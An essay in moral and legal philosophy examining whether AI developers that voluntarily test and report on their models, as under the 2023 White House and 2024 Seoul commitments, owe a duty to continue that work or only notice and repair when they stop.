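# Whether Voluntary AI Safety Commitments Create a Duty to Continue Them

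## The question and what developers have volunteered

Companies that build the most capable AI models do a good deal of safety work that no law required when they began it. They test their models for dangerous abilities, let outsiders test them too, report failures, and publish policies on what they will do if a test finds something alarming. Governments have encouraged this work by collecting public pledges, at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Moral philosophers and courts both recognize cases in which someone who freely began something was not free simply to stop. The question here is whether AI developers are in that position, and what they owe if they stop.

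### A developer that stops before its fourth release

Take an invented example. A developer has released three models. Before each release an outside body tested the model to see how much it could help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer published the results. Before the fourth release the developer calls off the outside test. No law requires it. The history can vary in four ways:

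- Variant A: the developer never spoke of future releases. It arranged the test three times and left it at that.
- Variant B: the developer said that it would do this for every release.
- Variant C: the developer said so, and reserved the right to revise its policy.
- Variant D: the developer said nothing about the future, but a government office closed its own testing programme because the developer was already doing the work.

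In B and C, the developer has made a voluntary commitment, meaning a public statement that it will do safety work that no law required when it made the statement. In A and D, the developer has only a practice, meaning work it does repeatedly without having said that the work will continue. All four also cover only some risks. For example, a test for biological weapons doesn't measure the risk of cyberattacks.

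Variant D adds reliance to variant A. Reliance is acting, or refraining from acting, because one expects somebody else to do something. The office gave up its own programme because it expected the developer to keep testing, and it cannot rebuild a testing team in the week before a release. People may expect a fourth test in variant A too, and three out of three is decent evidence for one. But predicting something does not by itself give a person a claim to it. A commuter can predict that a café will open at seven and still have no complaint against the owner who sleeps in. Someone with a reasonable expectation also has a claim that the other party meet it. A large part of the dispute is whether three tests in a row can turn the prediction into such a claim.

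### Four questions inside one

Whether the developer "has a duty" involves several questions, and the first is what would trigger the duty. The trigger could be the developer's words (B and C), its regular conduct (A), or somebody's reliance (D). It could also be the danger of the model. In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House wrote that companies have "a duty to make sure their products are safe" before offering them to the public. A duty based on danger would apply even to a developer that had never tested anything. If it exists, the fourth model needs adequate testing under every variant, regardless of the three earlier tests. The narrower question is whether having begun testing adds an obligation that would not otherwise exist.

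Another question is to whom the developer owes the duty. In Variant D, the obvious claimant is the government office. In other cases, the candidates include customers, the general public, employees who took their jobs because of the policy, and rivals who accepted the same burdens. The answer matters because a claimant can usually waive a claim. The office could tell the developer it may stop, but the public has no easy way to do that. A claimant may also have nowhere to bring a claim. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of where current AI governance comes under strain, found no forum before which the leading developers must justify their safety decisions. A duty to the public could therefore exist with nobody able to enforce it.

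Most confusion is about what the duty requires. A duty to continue requires a developer to go on with the safety work itself, which here means testing the fourth model. Exit duties are what a developer may owe when it stops: notice, reasons, time for others to adjust, and repair of losses. The kind of reliance in Variant D may support only exit duties, although the case looks at first like the best one for a duty to continue. If the developer gives the office a year's notice and the office reopens its programme in that time, it is hard to see what complaint the office has left.

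Finally, the duty must be able to end, or a developer that once ran a bad test would have to run it forever. It might end when a law replaces the commitment or when the test stops being informative. In Variant C, the developer also reserves the right to revise its policy. This could mean that the developer owes nothing once it changes its mind, or that it must publicly revise the policy before acting differently. The second reading would rule out skipping the test in March and amending the policy in June.

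### Wrong, unlawful, or merely embarrassing

Whether a company has a moral duty to keep a voluntary safety commitment is a separate question from whether breaking it would bring legal penalties or damage the company's reputation. In *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, described company safety policies as "voluntary and unenforceable" and argued that companies can violate them without serious repercussions. That argument does not address whether violating them is wrong. A reader who replied to the center's newsletter disagreed about the repercussions, saying that a company that abandons a pledge looks untrustworthy to regulators and to its own staff. The reader added that the company may face liability for deceptive advertising if it used the pledge to sell a product, and further liability if it has shareholders who could have been misled.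 In *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"*, the law firm Kelley Drye also expected legal consequences, predicting that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, would find ways to enforce the 2023 pledges.

Those routes depend on misleading statements. Two older legal ideas address the question of stopping more directly. Promissory estoppel lets a court enforce a promise without a contract because someone foreseeably relied on it. It needs something like a promise, so it suits B better than A. In negligence law, an undertaking is voluntary protective work that can create a duty of care, and it can consist of conduct alone.

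Game theorists use "commitment" in another sense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines making a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or would leave one worse off. By that definition, the developer in variant B has committed itself only if it could not break its word without being worse off. Moral obligation does not require this, because a promise is still a promise when the promisor would lose nothing by breaking it. If anything, the other party had to trust the promisor because the promise was easy to break.

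### The work that developers volunteer

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, which itself evaluates AI models, described evaluations designed to draw out a model's full capabilities, typically during training and both before and after deployment. Red-teaming is a form of evaluation in which people deliberately attack the model to look for misuse that its makers missed. Incident reporting means telling an authority or the public when something has gone wrong. Definitions of an incident vary. The Institute for Law & AI explained in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the European Commission includes serious cybersecurity breaches of a model or the infrastructure it runs on.

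A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Many frameworks rest on if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through one in detail. The "if" is a model that could walk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon, which is close to the invented example. The "then" is whatever protection the developer has said must be in place by that point. METR noted that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment, and that developers may update these policies over time. So a typical framework has the form of variant C.

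### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed the first set of commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The eight commitments ranged from watermarking to protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. It puts the average score for publicly documented compliance at 53%.

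Two of the eight commitments are relevant to the fourth release. The companies committed to internal and external red-teaming "for all major public releases of new models within scope", with help from independent experts and attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks. They also committed to publish reports on significant new releases, including the safety evaluations they had conducted, as far as they could responsibly disclose them. These commitments are substantially the same as variant B but less specific, since a company could change its outside testers from one release to the next without breaking them.

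The companies stated that they intend the commitments "to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This is unusually clear about what ends a voluntary commitment, and it does not mention competitive pressure or a change of president. Wang and colleagues observed that nobody undid the commitments when the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. But "intend" is weaker than "promise", and the companies did not specify whose regulations count, which matters now that laws in the European Union and some American states cover some of the same issues.

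The scope clause narrows the commitments more than the duration clause does. Where a commitment mentions particular models, the July signatories limited it to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and their examples of that frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The White House's September text for the second round, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead applies such commitments to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

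Suppose the best model in the industry rates 100 for overall power and the developer's own best rates 80. The September wording would cover a new model from that developer rated 90, but the July wording would not. Neither would cover a cheaper model rated 75, even if it were very good at biology. Only a model rated above 100 would fall under both. A company that always trails the leader might therefore never have to test a model under the July wording, but it would have to test each new flagship under the September wording.

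Even this assumes that "current" means current at the time of release. If it means current in July 2023, any model stronger than the best one at that time is permanently in scope. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), read the July text as covering only the next generation of models, which leaves open whether the generation after that is covered. It is also unclear whether the original seven companies adopted the September wording. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* contains the July version.

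The signatories did not include a right to revise the commitments or a procedure for leaving them. They also did not say what a bad test result would oblige them to do. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien counted the companies' failure to explain how red-teaming would inform release decisions among the notable omissions. A developer could test a model, find that it helps with biological weapons, report this, and release the model without breaking the commitment.

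### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Seoul signatories partly filled that gap. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The number later reached twenty, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, commits each organisation to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework must set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each organisation also commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep risks below its thresholds.

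The commitments have no end date. The signatories wrote that their approaches "may evolve in the future", and that when this happens they will be transparent about it, "including their reasons, through public updates". A signatory that changes course therefore owes the public an explanation, but not advance notice, time to adjust or any repair. The right to revise covers only the organisations' approaches to meeting three stated outcomes, one of which is that they identify, assess and manage risks effectively. On a natural reading, signatories may change how they pursue these outcomes but must still meet them.

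A developer that cancelled the outside test for the fourth release and published its reasons could reasonably argue that it had kept its commitments, and a critic could reasonably argue that it had not. The signatories affirmed a commitment to current best practices, and named external red-teaming among them, in a passage that the right to revise does not expressly cover. But in the numbered paragraphs they agreed only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all".

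### An argument from neighbouring cases

Nobody appears to have published a study specifically on whether a developer that volunteers safety work must continue it. The closest thing is an argument among practitioners. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls a voluntary framework, with a version that dropped several earlier commitments. Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the old policy, so this was a real case of variant C.

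Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the change, which he had led from inside the company. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that binding commitments about a fast-moving field can hold a company to measures that do little for safety. He wanted people to judge each revision on its merits, with no presumption against change. He also conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself not to change course, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the company broke promises, whatever right to revise it had kept on paper, because employees had told outsiders that the policy was a real constraint and people had relied on it.

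The two positions are closer than they sound. Mowshowitz added that essentially no one was asking Anthropic to keep the old commitments purely because it had made them, even if that led to a pause that made no sense. He wanted the company to answer for breaking them. In the terms above, he was asking for something like exit duties, and hardly anyone in the argument was defending a pure duty to continue.

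The rest of the argument relies largely on analogy, and some of the analogies are closer than others. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw on liability rules in nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare to propose how AI developers should document their safety work. They focus on transparency and liability for harm, and give no special attention to stopping. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) starts from the duties of people, such as company managers, who exercise discretion over interests central to someone else's welfare. It argues that a developer can take on duties of this kind through how it designs a system, even where its contract terms disclaim them.

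*Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) addresses the case closest in moral structure, that of firms that sell AI companions. It holds that a firm which cultivates expectations must either make sure the product can sustain them or stop cultivating them, and that a disclaimer does not cancel this obligation. Applied to variant C, this would mean that a right to revise in the small print does not release the developer from the expectations it created. But the companion firm designs its product to produce reliance, knows that it will, and profits from it. The developer in variant A published three sets of test results and may never have invited anyone to rely on getting a fourth.

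## Promises, expectations and reliance in moral philosophy

Most people think that a promise binds whoever makes it, so the obvious way to show that a developer must test its fourth model is to show that it promised to. Whether it did depends on what a promise is. In his *Treatise* of 1739–40, David Hume found it mysterious that anyone could create an obligation just by speaking, and compared the act to transubstantiation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) surveys later attempts to explain it. Some philosophers treat promising as a social practice with rules. Others hold that a promise raises an expectation and that breaking it is wrong because it disappoints that expectation, or that a promise gives someone else authority over what the speaker does. These philosophers all agree that a friend who offers a promise of a lift home is bound by it, but they disagree about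 whether a company makes a promise when it publishes a policy.

### Promising as a practice

Hume thought people invented promising because they gain by cooperating with strangers but can't count on strangers to return favours. Before a farmer spends a day helping with someone else's harvest, he wants a promise of help in return, not just a statement of intent.

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that the duty to keep promises rests on fairness. The central rule of promising is that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances must do X, unless some excusing condition holds. People who make promises benefit from the practice because others believe them. Rawls held that anyone who voluntarily accepts the benefits of a just institution must do their part under its rules. On this view, someone who breaks a promise free-rides on the people who keep theirs.

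In variant A, the developer made no promise under this practice, because running a test three times isn't a way of promising. In variant B it probably did make one, but Rawls said little about what the appropriate circumstances are, so his account doesn't settle whether a sentence in a corporate policy counts. In variant C, what the developer owes depends on what people generally take a reserved right to mean.

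The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave up this kind of view for two reasons, which an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes. First, he imagined two hunters from different societies on opposite banks of a river, each with the other's lost weapon at his feet. They could surely bind themselves to return the weapons, although they share no institution. Second, he thought the practice view is wrong about who the victim is. Van Roojen explains in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe* that if a broken promise were an offence against the practice, everyone who upholds it could complain equally and could forgive the promisor. But the promisor owes the apology to the promisee, and only she can forgive him.

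The second objection is weaker when applied to a public safety pledge. Such a pledge has no single promisee, and a rival that kept its own pledge may well have a grievance against a company that dropped one. If governments accept pledges in place of laws, they do so partly because some companies honour them, and a company that quits has benefited from the others' compliance. But Rawls's argument depends on an institution with settled rules, and the custom of signing AI safety pledges is only a few years old.

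### Scanlon's four principles

Scanlon set out his alternative in "Promises and Practices" (1990) and *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He began with what people owe to anyone whose expectations they have raised, whether or not they promised anything. He tested principles by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject them, given the burdens they would place on some people and the burdens others would bear without them, and he arrived at four. Pomona College's course notes *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) point out that only the last requires a person to do what he led others to expect. The first three let him warn or compensate those people instead.

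*Scanlon's Principle M* (Lee, 2010) reproduces a principle against manipulation: one person may not get another to do something by leading her to expect a return he does not intend to make, when he can foresee that she will suffer significant loss. A developer would violate Principle M by publishing three sets of results so that a government office would close its own testing programme, while planning to stop publishing. Because the wrong lies in the plan to stop, the principle doesn't apply to a developer that meant to continue and later changed its mind.

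Principle D, as quoted in *A simple theory of promising* (Owens 2006), requires one to take due care "not to lead others to form reasonable but false expectations" about one's conduct when they stand to lose significantly by relying on those expectations. A spokesman who tells the office that outside testing is routine, without checking whether the budget covers a fourth round, breaks Principle D even if he believes what he says.

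Under Principle L, on loss prevention, someone who has led others to expect an action, deliberately or carelessly, must take reasonable steps to protect them from the loss they would suffer if he didn't perform it. Either testing the fourth model or warning the office early enough would satisfy this requirement, so Principle L supports exit duties.

Principle F, on fidelity, is the one that can require the test itself. Suppose that in variant B an official has read the developer's statement that it will test every release. Principle F has six conditions:

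1. The developer voluntarily and intentionally leads the official to expect the fourth test, unless she consents to its not happening.
2. The developer knows that she wants assurance of this.
3. The developer acts with the aim of giving her that assurance, and has good reason to believe that it has done so.
4. The official knows that the developer has these beliefs and intentions.
5. The developer intends her to know this, and knows that she does.
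6. The official knows that the developer has this knowledge and intention.

If all six hold, the developer must run the test unless she consents to its not doing so or it has some special justification. *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises* (Thomsen 2011) gives Scanlon's later version, which adds that the speaker must act free of objectionable constraint and with an adequate understanding of the situation. A company might say that it signed a pledge only because a government threatened to legislate. That pressure isn't obviously objectionable, since legislating is a normal function of government.

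The third condition keeps ordinary remarks from becoming binding. In van Roojen's example, a man tells someone that he is off to the hardware store and realizes halfway there that it doesn't stock the parts he needs. He doesn't have to keep going, because he wasn't trying to assure anyone of anything. A passing mention of outside testing in a company blog post is similar. A safety framework is harder to describe that way, because companies presumably publish one largely to reassure outsiders.

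The last three conditions require the two parties to understand each other. An official who has corresponded with the developer about its policy may meet all three. Most of the public have never heard of the policy, so they expect nothing from it. On Scanlon's account, a statement addressed to the whole world may therefore create a duty only to a few hundred people who follow the subject.

Those people needn't show that they relied on the statement. Scanlon discusses a man with an embarrassing secret who gets a promise that the listener won't repeat it. The man would have done nothing differently without the promise, yet breaking it would still wrong him. Thomsen explains that such a person values peace of mind but mainly wants the secret kept. Most people who would like a model tested for help with biological weapons are in his position, since there is little they could do differently whether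 or not it is tested. Judith Jarvis Thomson took a stricter view. She held that a promise invites someone to plan around it, and on a reliance view of that kind, breaking it wrongs that person only if they lose by it. On Thomson's view, the developer in variant B would wrong only the people who had arranged something around the fourth test.

### The circularity objection

Principle F explains the developer's duty by the official's expectation that it will run the test. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace argued in 2003 that this explanation is circular if she expects the test for the natural reason, which is that the developer said it would run one and would do wrong not to. She can rely on the developer being bound by Principle F only if it is already bound. But it is bound only if the first condition holds, which requires that she already expect the test. So she needs some other ground for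 her expectation before Principle F can supply one.

Drawing on the practice view, Kolodny and Wallace argue that the practice of promising gives the promisee an initial reason to expect performance. Scanlon's Principle F then explains why breaking the promise wrongs her in particular. But this account gives up the point of Scanlon's theory, which was to do without social practices.

Scanlon's own reply was that it is wrong even to try to give someone a false expectation about one's plans. If the official thinks the developer cares about avoiding that wrong, she can infer that it intends to test, and her expectation can rest on that. Thomsen reports that several critics think this gives her the wrong sort of assurance. The problem appears in variant B, where the developer can sincerely intend in January to run the test and change its mind in May.

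Van Roojen compares the official's reasoning to a puzzle of Thomas Schelling's, in which two people must meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Most people Schelling asked chose Grand Central Station. This was sensible even though each had reason to go only if the other would. A weak initial reason was enough, because each person's confidence gave the other more reason to go. In the same way, the developer's statement of intent gives the official some reason to expect the test. Her expectation gives the developer a reason under Principle F to run it, which makes her more confident that it will. Van Roojen's reply works well for developers, because they have usually given several such weak initial reasons already. Three earlier tests don't bind anyone in variant A, but in variant B they make the developer's statement easier to believe, which helps the statement to bind.

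*Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising* (Encarnacion 2024) defends Scanlon against Kolodny and Wallace but argues that his theory wrongly implies that some people can't make binding promises. Scanlon's own example is a profligate friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. If nobody expects him to repay a loan, Scanlon's Principle F can't oblige him to. By the same reasoning, a developer that had dropped enough commitments would create no expectations with its next one, and so would owe nothing under it. This is hard to believe, because it would let a company avoid obligations by being unreliable.

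Nicholas Southwood and Daniel Friedrich avoid this result by basing the duty on an invitation to trust rather than on an expectation. On their view, someone who promises invites another person to trust him, and the obligation arises when she accepts, whether or not she is confident he will perform. This also reduces the circularity, since her confidence no longer has to exist before the obligation does. An unreliable developer would still owe the test to an official who accepted its invitation, but not to one who refused.

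### Promises as grants of authority

Owens thinks all these theories start in the wrong place. He imagines a man whose friend has hired a coach to take people to an anti-war demonstration. The man hasn't decided whether to go, but he predicts that he will, and tells his friend it would be reasonable to save him a seat. He must be sincere, have decent evidence, and warn his friend if he finds that he won't be there. But if Saturday's newspaper convinces him that the war is justified, he has no duty to march. If he had promised to go, a warning would not have been enough.

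A prediction may tell a friend as much as a promise would. Owens argues that if promises existed to give people information, such predictions and promises should carry the same duties. He concludes that a promise gives the promisee the right to decide whether the promisor must act. People want that right for its own sake, and a promisor who kept the option of sending a warning instead of acting would not have granted it.

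Seana Shiffrin also looks beyond expectations and argues that the relationship between the two parties makes a promise binding. She objects to theories that model promising on promises between strangers. Her account fits a developer and a testing body that have worked together for three releases better than it fits a developer and the public. Both philosophers treat promising as a power to create obligations. Ronquist, in *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking*, objects to a common argument for that power on the grounds that it might be valuable for people to have it, but that alone doesn't show that they do.

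Owens holds that nobody can promise by accident, because a person must intend to take on an obligation and communicate that intention. Patrick Atiyah disagreed, holding that a promise is valid whenever others can reasonably take someone's behavior as a sign that he means to bind himself. Owens answers with the example of a groom who believes he is at a rehearsal, with an old flame standing in for the bride, when the ceremony is real. The groom has given every sign of binding himself to the stand-in, but surely he needn't give up marrying his bride.

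This is relevant to variant B and to Karnofsky's concession that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. A reasonable impression of that kind might be enough to create a promise on Atiyah's view, but it is not enough on Owens's, although a company that creates a false impression still has to correct it.

The 2023 White House signatories chose the verb "intend", and Owens discusses a case about that verb from Charles Fried. A man sells a house, keeps the lot next door, and says that he intends to build a home there. Years later he sells the lot to someone who puts up a gas station. Owens thinks that the seller need not have wronged the buyer, provided that he was sincere and made no promise. The signatories have a weaker defense than the seller, because they called their statements commitments and announced them at the White House, which suggests that they meant to take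 on an obligation.

### Kant's walk

The housewives of Königsberg are said to have set their clocks by Immanuel Kant's daily walk. Freunde Kants' *Kant's Life* compares such stories to caricature, and adds that Kant became so regular only in his later years. Suppose the story is true, and one afternoon he stays in to finish a chapter. Without his walk to set them by, the clocks go wrong, and a woman misses her coach.

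Her reliance was reasonable and left her worse off, but she still has no complaint against Kant. He made no promise, wasn't trying to assure anyone, and gave nobody authority over how he spent his afternoons. The developer in variant A is much like him. Unlike Kant, it published its results, but they describe models that already exist.

Now suppose Kant learns that his neighbors set their clocks by his daily walk. When a cold keeps him home, he could send a servant out to tell them, and it seems rather unkind not to. He would have this duty because he could easily prevent a loss. It is like other duties to help that people have without making a promise, and it doesn't require him to walk.

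Suppose next that the town has sold its church clock because Kant's walks are so reliable, and that he knows this. A message on the day would no longer be enough, because the town needs time to buy another clock. The office in variant D needs time in the same way. The more that people have given up because they relied on something, the longer the notice has to be. Even so, Kant doesn't have to continue his walks for the rest of his life.

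He might have to walk tomorrow, though. In a footnote, Owens considers someone who makes a prediction on shaky evidence when others will suffer significant loss by relying on it. If he can't practicably warn or compensate them, he may have to make the prediction true, because nothing else will prevent the loss. If a developer carelessly told the office to expect a fourth test and cancelled it a week before release, a warning would come too late to help, and compensation would be little use if the model helped someone make a weapon. The developer would then have to run the test or hold back the release until the office could test the model itself. This duty to continue would exist without a promise, but it would be temporary and would depend on the earlier carelessness.

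Philosophers disagree about whether encouraging someone to rely on you amounts to a promise. If Kant tells the town to set its clocks by him, Thomson could say that he has made a promise, because promising is inviting reliance. Owens's man at the demonstration also told his friend that it was reasonable to rely on him, but Owens thinks he owed only a warning. Much depends on the wording. "I'm usually out by half past three" describes a habit, while "You can count on me" sounds like a promise. A developer that tells an office it can safely close its programme has said something close to "You can count on me".

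Profit matters less than one might expect. Suppose the shopkeepers bring Kant free coffee because his walks save them the price of a clock. If they give it in exchange for the walks, he has made a bargain and should keep it. If he merely enjoys the coffee, he has promised nothing, but he has little ground to complain about the burden of giving notice. If he persuaded the town to sell its clock so that he would get the coffee, while planning to stop walking, he has violated Principle M. A company that cites its own testing as a reason not to pass a testing law should consider which of these cases it resembles. If it was honest and later changes its mind, Principle L at least requires it to tell legislators in time for them to act.

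### Who could accept the promise, and who could cancel it

Stephen Darwall holds that every promise is made to someone, who must be free to refuse it. Owens agrees that a promise needs acceptance, although silence usually counts as acceptance. The public has no way to refuse a safety pledge, and its silence may only mean that it hasn't heard of the pledge. Liberman (2020) calls a case marginal for a theory when the theory cannot easily explain why a promise has any moral force. Pledges to the public look marginal for both Scanlon's and Owens's theories.

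One solution is for somebody to accept the promise on the public's behalf. Albrecht, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, allows a promisor to accept as a proxy for someone who can't, but only if the promisor is already responsible for that person, as a parent is for a young child. A developer doesn't have that relationship with the public. A government has a better claim to accept for the public, and the White House arguably accepted the 2023 commitments for Americans. But whoever has the authority to accept a promise can normally release the promisor too. A later president could then release the developers from the commitments, even if the public objected.

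Hallie Liberto argues that a promise can bind before its promisee has accepted it, and even before anyone has settled who the promisee is. On this view, someone who first reads a developer's policy two years after publication could accept it then. The view makes it easier for the public to receive a promise but harder for anyone to release the developer from it, since each new reader would have to agree.

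Kyle Fruh argues that an oath binds the person who swears it without being owed to anyone. A public safety pledge resembles an oath of office in some ways, but if it works as Fruh describes, no one has a special right to complain when the developer breaks it, and no one can release the developer from it. That is a problem if the pledge requires a technical test that may be obsolete in three years. Letting the developer release itself is no better because, as Hobbes argued, someone who is bound only to himself can release himself whenever he likes, and so is not bound.

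The claims of identifiable people are easier to defend than those of the public, because an official, a testing body or an employee can accept a developer's promise and later agree to change it. The public's claim to safe models is probably stronger when it rests on the danger of the models than when it rests on a promise.

### What a right to revise leaves standing

Scanlon thought that avoiding Principle F should be easy. A speaker need only add, "This is my present intention, but of course I may change my mind." Thomsen explains that nobody could reasonably reject a principle with this exception, because adding a sentence burdens the speaker very little and being able to rely on assurances is very valuable. The developer in variant C has added the sentence, so it has no duty under Principle F to test the fourth model.

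Owens also holds that people can avoid a duty to perform by saying that they aren't promising, but he points out that they still have the duties that come with informing people. The developer in variant C has told everyone that it tests each release. While that statement stands, the developer must be sincere in making it, have good grounds for it, and warn people before it stops being true. This supports the stricter reading of the right to revise, on which the developer must change its policy before it acts differently.

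How prominently the developer states the reservation matters too. Owens imagines a speaker who makes wild claims to an audience he knows won't believe them, while more credulous people overhear. He didn't mean to mislead the people who overheard, but he should have realized that they might rely on him, and he has wronged them. A company is in a similar position if page thirty of its policy reserves a right to revise it, while its staff describe the policy to outsiders as a firm constraint.

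A qualifying phrase does not always limit a promise. Kant once promised the king, "as Your Majesty's loyal subject", to give no more public lectures on religion, and commentators have taken the phrase to free him when the king died. The philosopher Sorensen argues that it did not. If someone guarantees "as your devoted fan" that a set of guitar strings won't break, the guarantee still holds after he stops being a fan. Likewise, a developer that promises "as a company committed to safety" to test every model can't get out of the promise by becoming less committed to safety.

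### Changed circumstances and rivals

None of these philosophers thinks that every promise binds in all circumstances. Rawls allowed for excusing conditions and Scanlon for special justification. Joseph Raz offers a way to tell which considerations don't justify breaking a promise. He argues that a promise gives the promisor a reason to act and an "exclusionary reason" to disregard most considerations against acting. On this view, the developer in variant B can't cancel the test because it is expensive or delays the release by a week, since it accepted these ordinary burdens of testing when it made the promise. But it could consider cancelling if it learned that the test itself would leak instructions for a weapon.

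A test that has stopped being informative is a harder case. The developer has a good argument for replacing it but a much weaker one for not testing at all. For Owens, it would also matter who decides. If a man promises someone a lift home and then learns that she badly needs the exercise, he must still drive her if she insists. Similarly, a developer that doubts its test should tell the promisee and ask for a change. An office can answer that request but the public can't, so when the promise was made to the public, the developer has to decide for itself, and it stands to save money by finding the test useless.

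Competition is the excuse that developers are most likely to need. Hobbes thought that when no power exists to enforce an agreement, a reasonable suspicion that the other side won't perform makes it void. The suspicion must come from something that happened after the agreement, because a fear that didn't stop someone from promising can't excuse him from performing. The 2023 signatories already knew that they had competitors and that not all of them had signed. A rival's later withdrawal would be a new fact, but it would excuse a developer only if the original promise depended on what rivals did. The developer in variant B could have said that it would test every release for as long as its main competitors did. Instead it made an unconditional statement, for which it presumably got more credit.

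A developer might still argue that testing slows it down and lets a less careful company take the lead, so stopping the tests would be better for everyone's safety. If that were true in a particular case, it could be a special justification. But the developer could make the same argument before every release, and it would be judging its own case each time. If the argument were always accepted, very little of the commitment would remain, so the developer should at least have to show what has changed since it made the promise.

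### Pledges made together

Margaret Gilbert treats promises as one kind of joint commitment. When two people agree to go for a walk together, each openly expresses a readiness to commit them both, and each knows that the other has done so. This creates a single commitment that belongs to the pair. If one leaves halfway, the other has standing to object, even if she was getting bored and has lost nothing.

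If the seven original White House signatories made a joint commitment, each could demand that the others keep testing. No company could withdraw on its own, because it would have no separate commitment that it could rescind. The evidence that they made a joint commitment is mixed. They accepted one text and announced it together, but the text describes what each company will do with its own models. Seven people who sign the same gym contract on the same morning haven't committed themselves to one another. Gilbert requires each party to express to the others its readiness to be jointly committed, and a shared announcement addressed to the government doesn't clearly do that.

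A joint commitment would also have a drawback for the public, because the companies that made it could agree to end it, and might be glad to if they all found testing expensive. A government could prevent this only if it was a party to the commitment and had a say over whether the others could stop.

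## Stopping help that was never promised

The developer made no promise in variant A, where it ran three tests, or in variant D, where a government office closed its own programme because of those tests. If stopping is wrong in these cases, it must be because of what stopping does to people. Philosophers have mostly debated this using cases of rescue and life support, asking whether someone who withdraws help harms people or merely fails to help them.

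Most people think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, imagines a rescue worker driving two badly injured men to hospital who sees a third man trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops to free him, the two will die, so she may drive on. But if the boulder were blocking her road, she may not push it onto the third man to get through, even though two people would again live and one would die. If calling off the fourth test counts as doing harm, the developer needs a very strong reason for it. If it counts as allowing harm, an ordinary reason such as cost might be enough.

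### Withdrawing aid

McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, studied cases in which someone removes a protection that another person needs to stay alive. In one case, a man jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter has placed a net below. If the man's enemy takes the net away, the enemy kills him. If the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people jumping from the building next door, he lets the first man die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, McMahan thought three factors explain the difference: who provided the protection, whether it needs anything more from that person, and whether it has started to work. Removing a protection counts as allowing harm only if the person removing it also provided it, and it either still needs his contribution or hasn't started to work.

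Lange's *On Fetal Rights* retells several of McMahan's examples. A boy plugs a leaking dike with his finger, but gets hungry after some hours and leaves. He lets the townspeople drown, because only his continued effort was keeping the sea out. A man seals a cracked pipe that was about to leak poison into someone's water, then later removes the seal. He kills, because the repair needed nothing more from him. A donor posts a cheque that would save someone's life, then intercepts it and tears it up. The donor lets that person die, because the money hadn't yet helped anyone.

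In variant A, the first three tests are finished, and the developer leaves the results in place. The fourth is help the developer has yet to give, like another hour with a finger in the dike, or, if it is already booked, help that has yet to arrive, like a cheque in the post. McMahan would say that cancelling it allows harm. Warren Quinn gives a closer example, in which a helpful man usually stokes his aged neighbor's furnace before it runs out of fuel. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbor dies of cold. However many winters he had stoked the furnace, he has allowed the death but hasn't killed his neighbor.

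A developer could still undo a finished repair, as the man with the pipe did. Suppose it trained its third model to refuse questions about making pathogens, then retrained the model to answer them because customers complained. That seems to be the same kind of act. Now suppose that a separate filter on the developer's servers had been blocking those questions, and the developer switched it off. People would be just as exposed, but McMahan would probably call this allowing harm, since he treats protection that keeps drawing on the provider's own resources as unfinished.

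Persson and Savulescu criticize this part of the analysis in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005). They argue that the claim that resources properly belong to the provider already includes a judgment about what he may do with them, and they suspect that McMahan calls such withdrawals letting die because he finds them permissible. They distinguish causing death from letting die by asking whether someone's decision changes the course of events. A doctor who pulls out a feeding tube causes the patient's death, whereas a doctor who doesn't hang another bag of nutrition when the last one runs out lets the patient die. By this test, a developer that never arranges a fourth test resembles the doctor who doesn't hang another bag. A developer that cancels a test it has already booked may be closer to the doctor who pulls out the tube.

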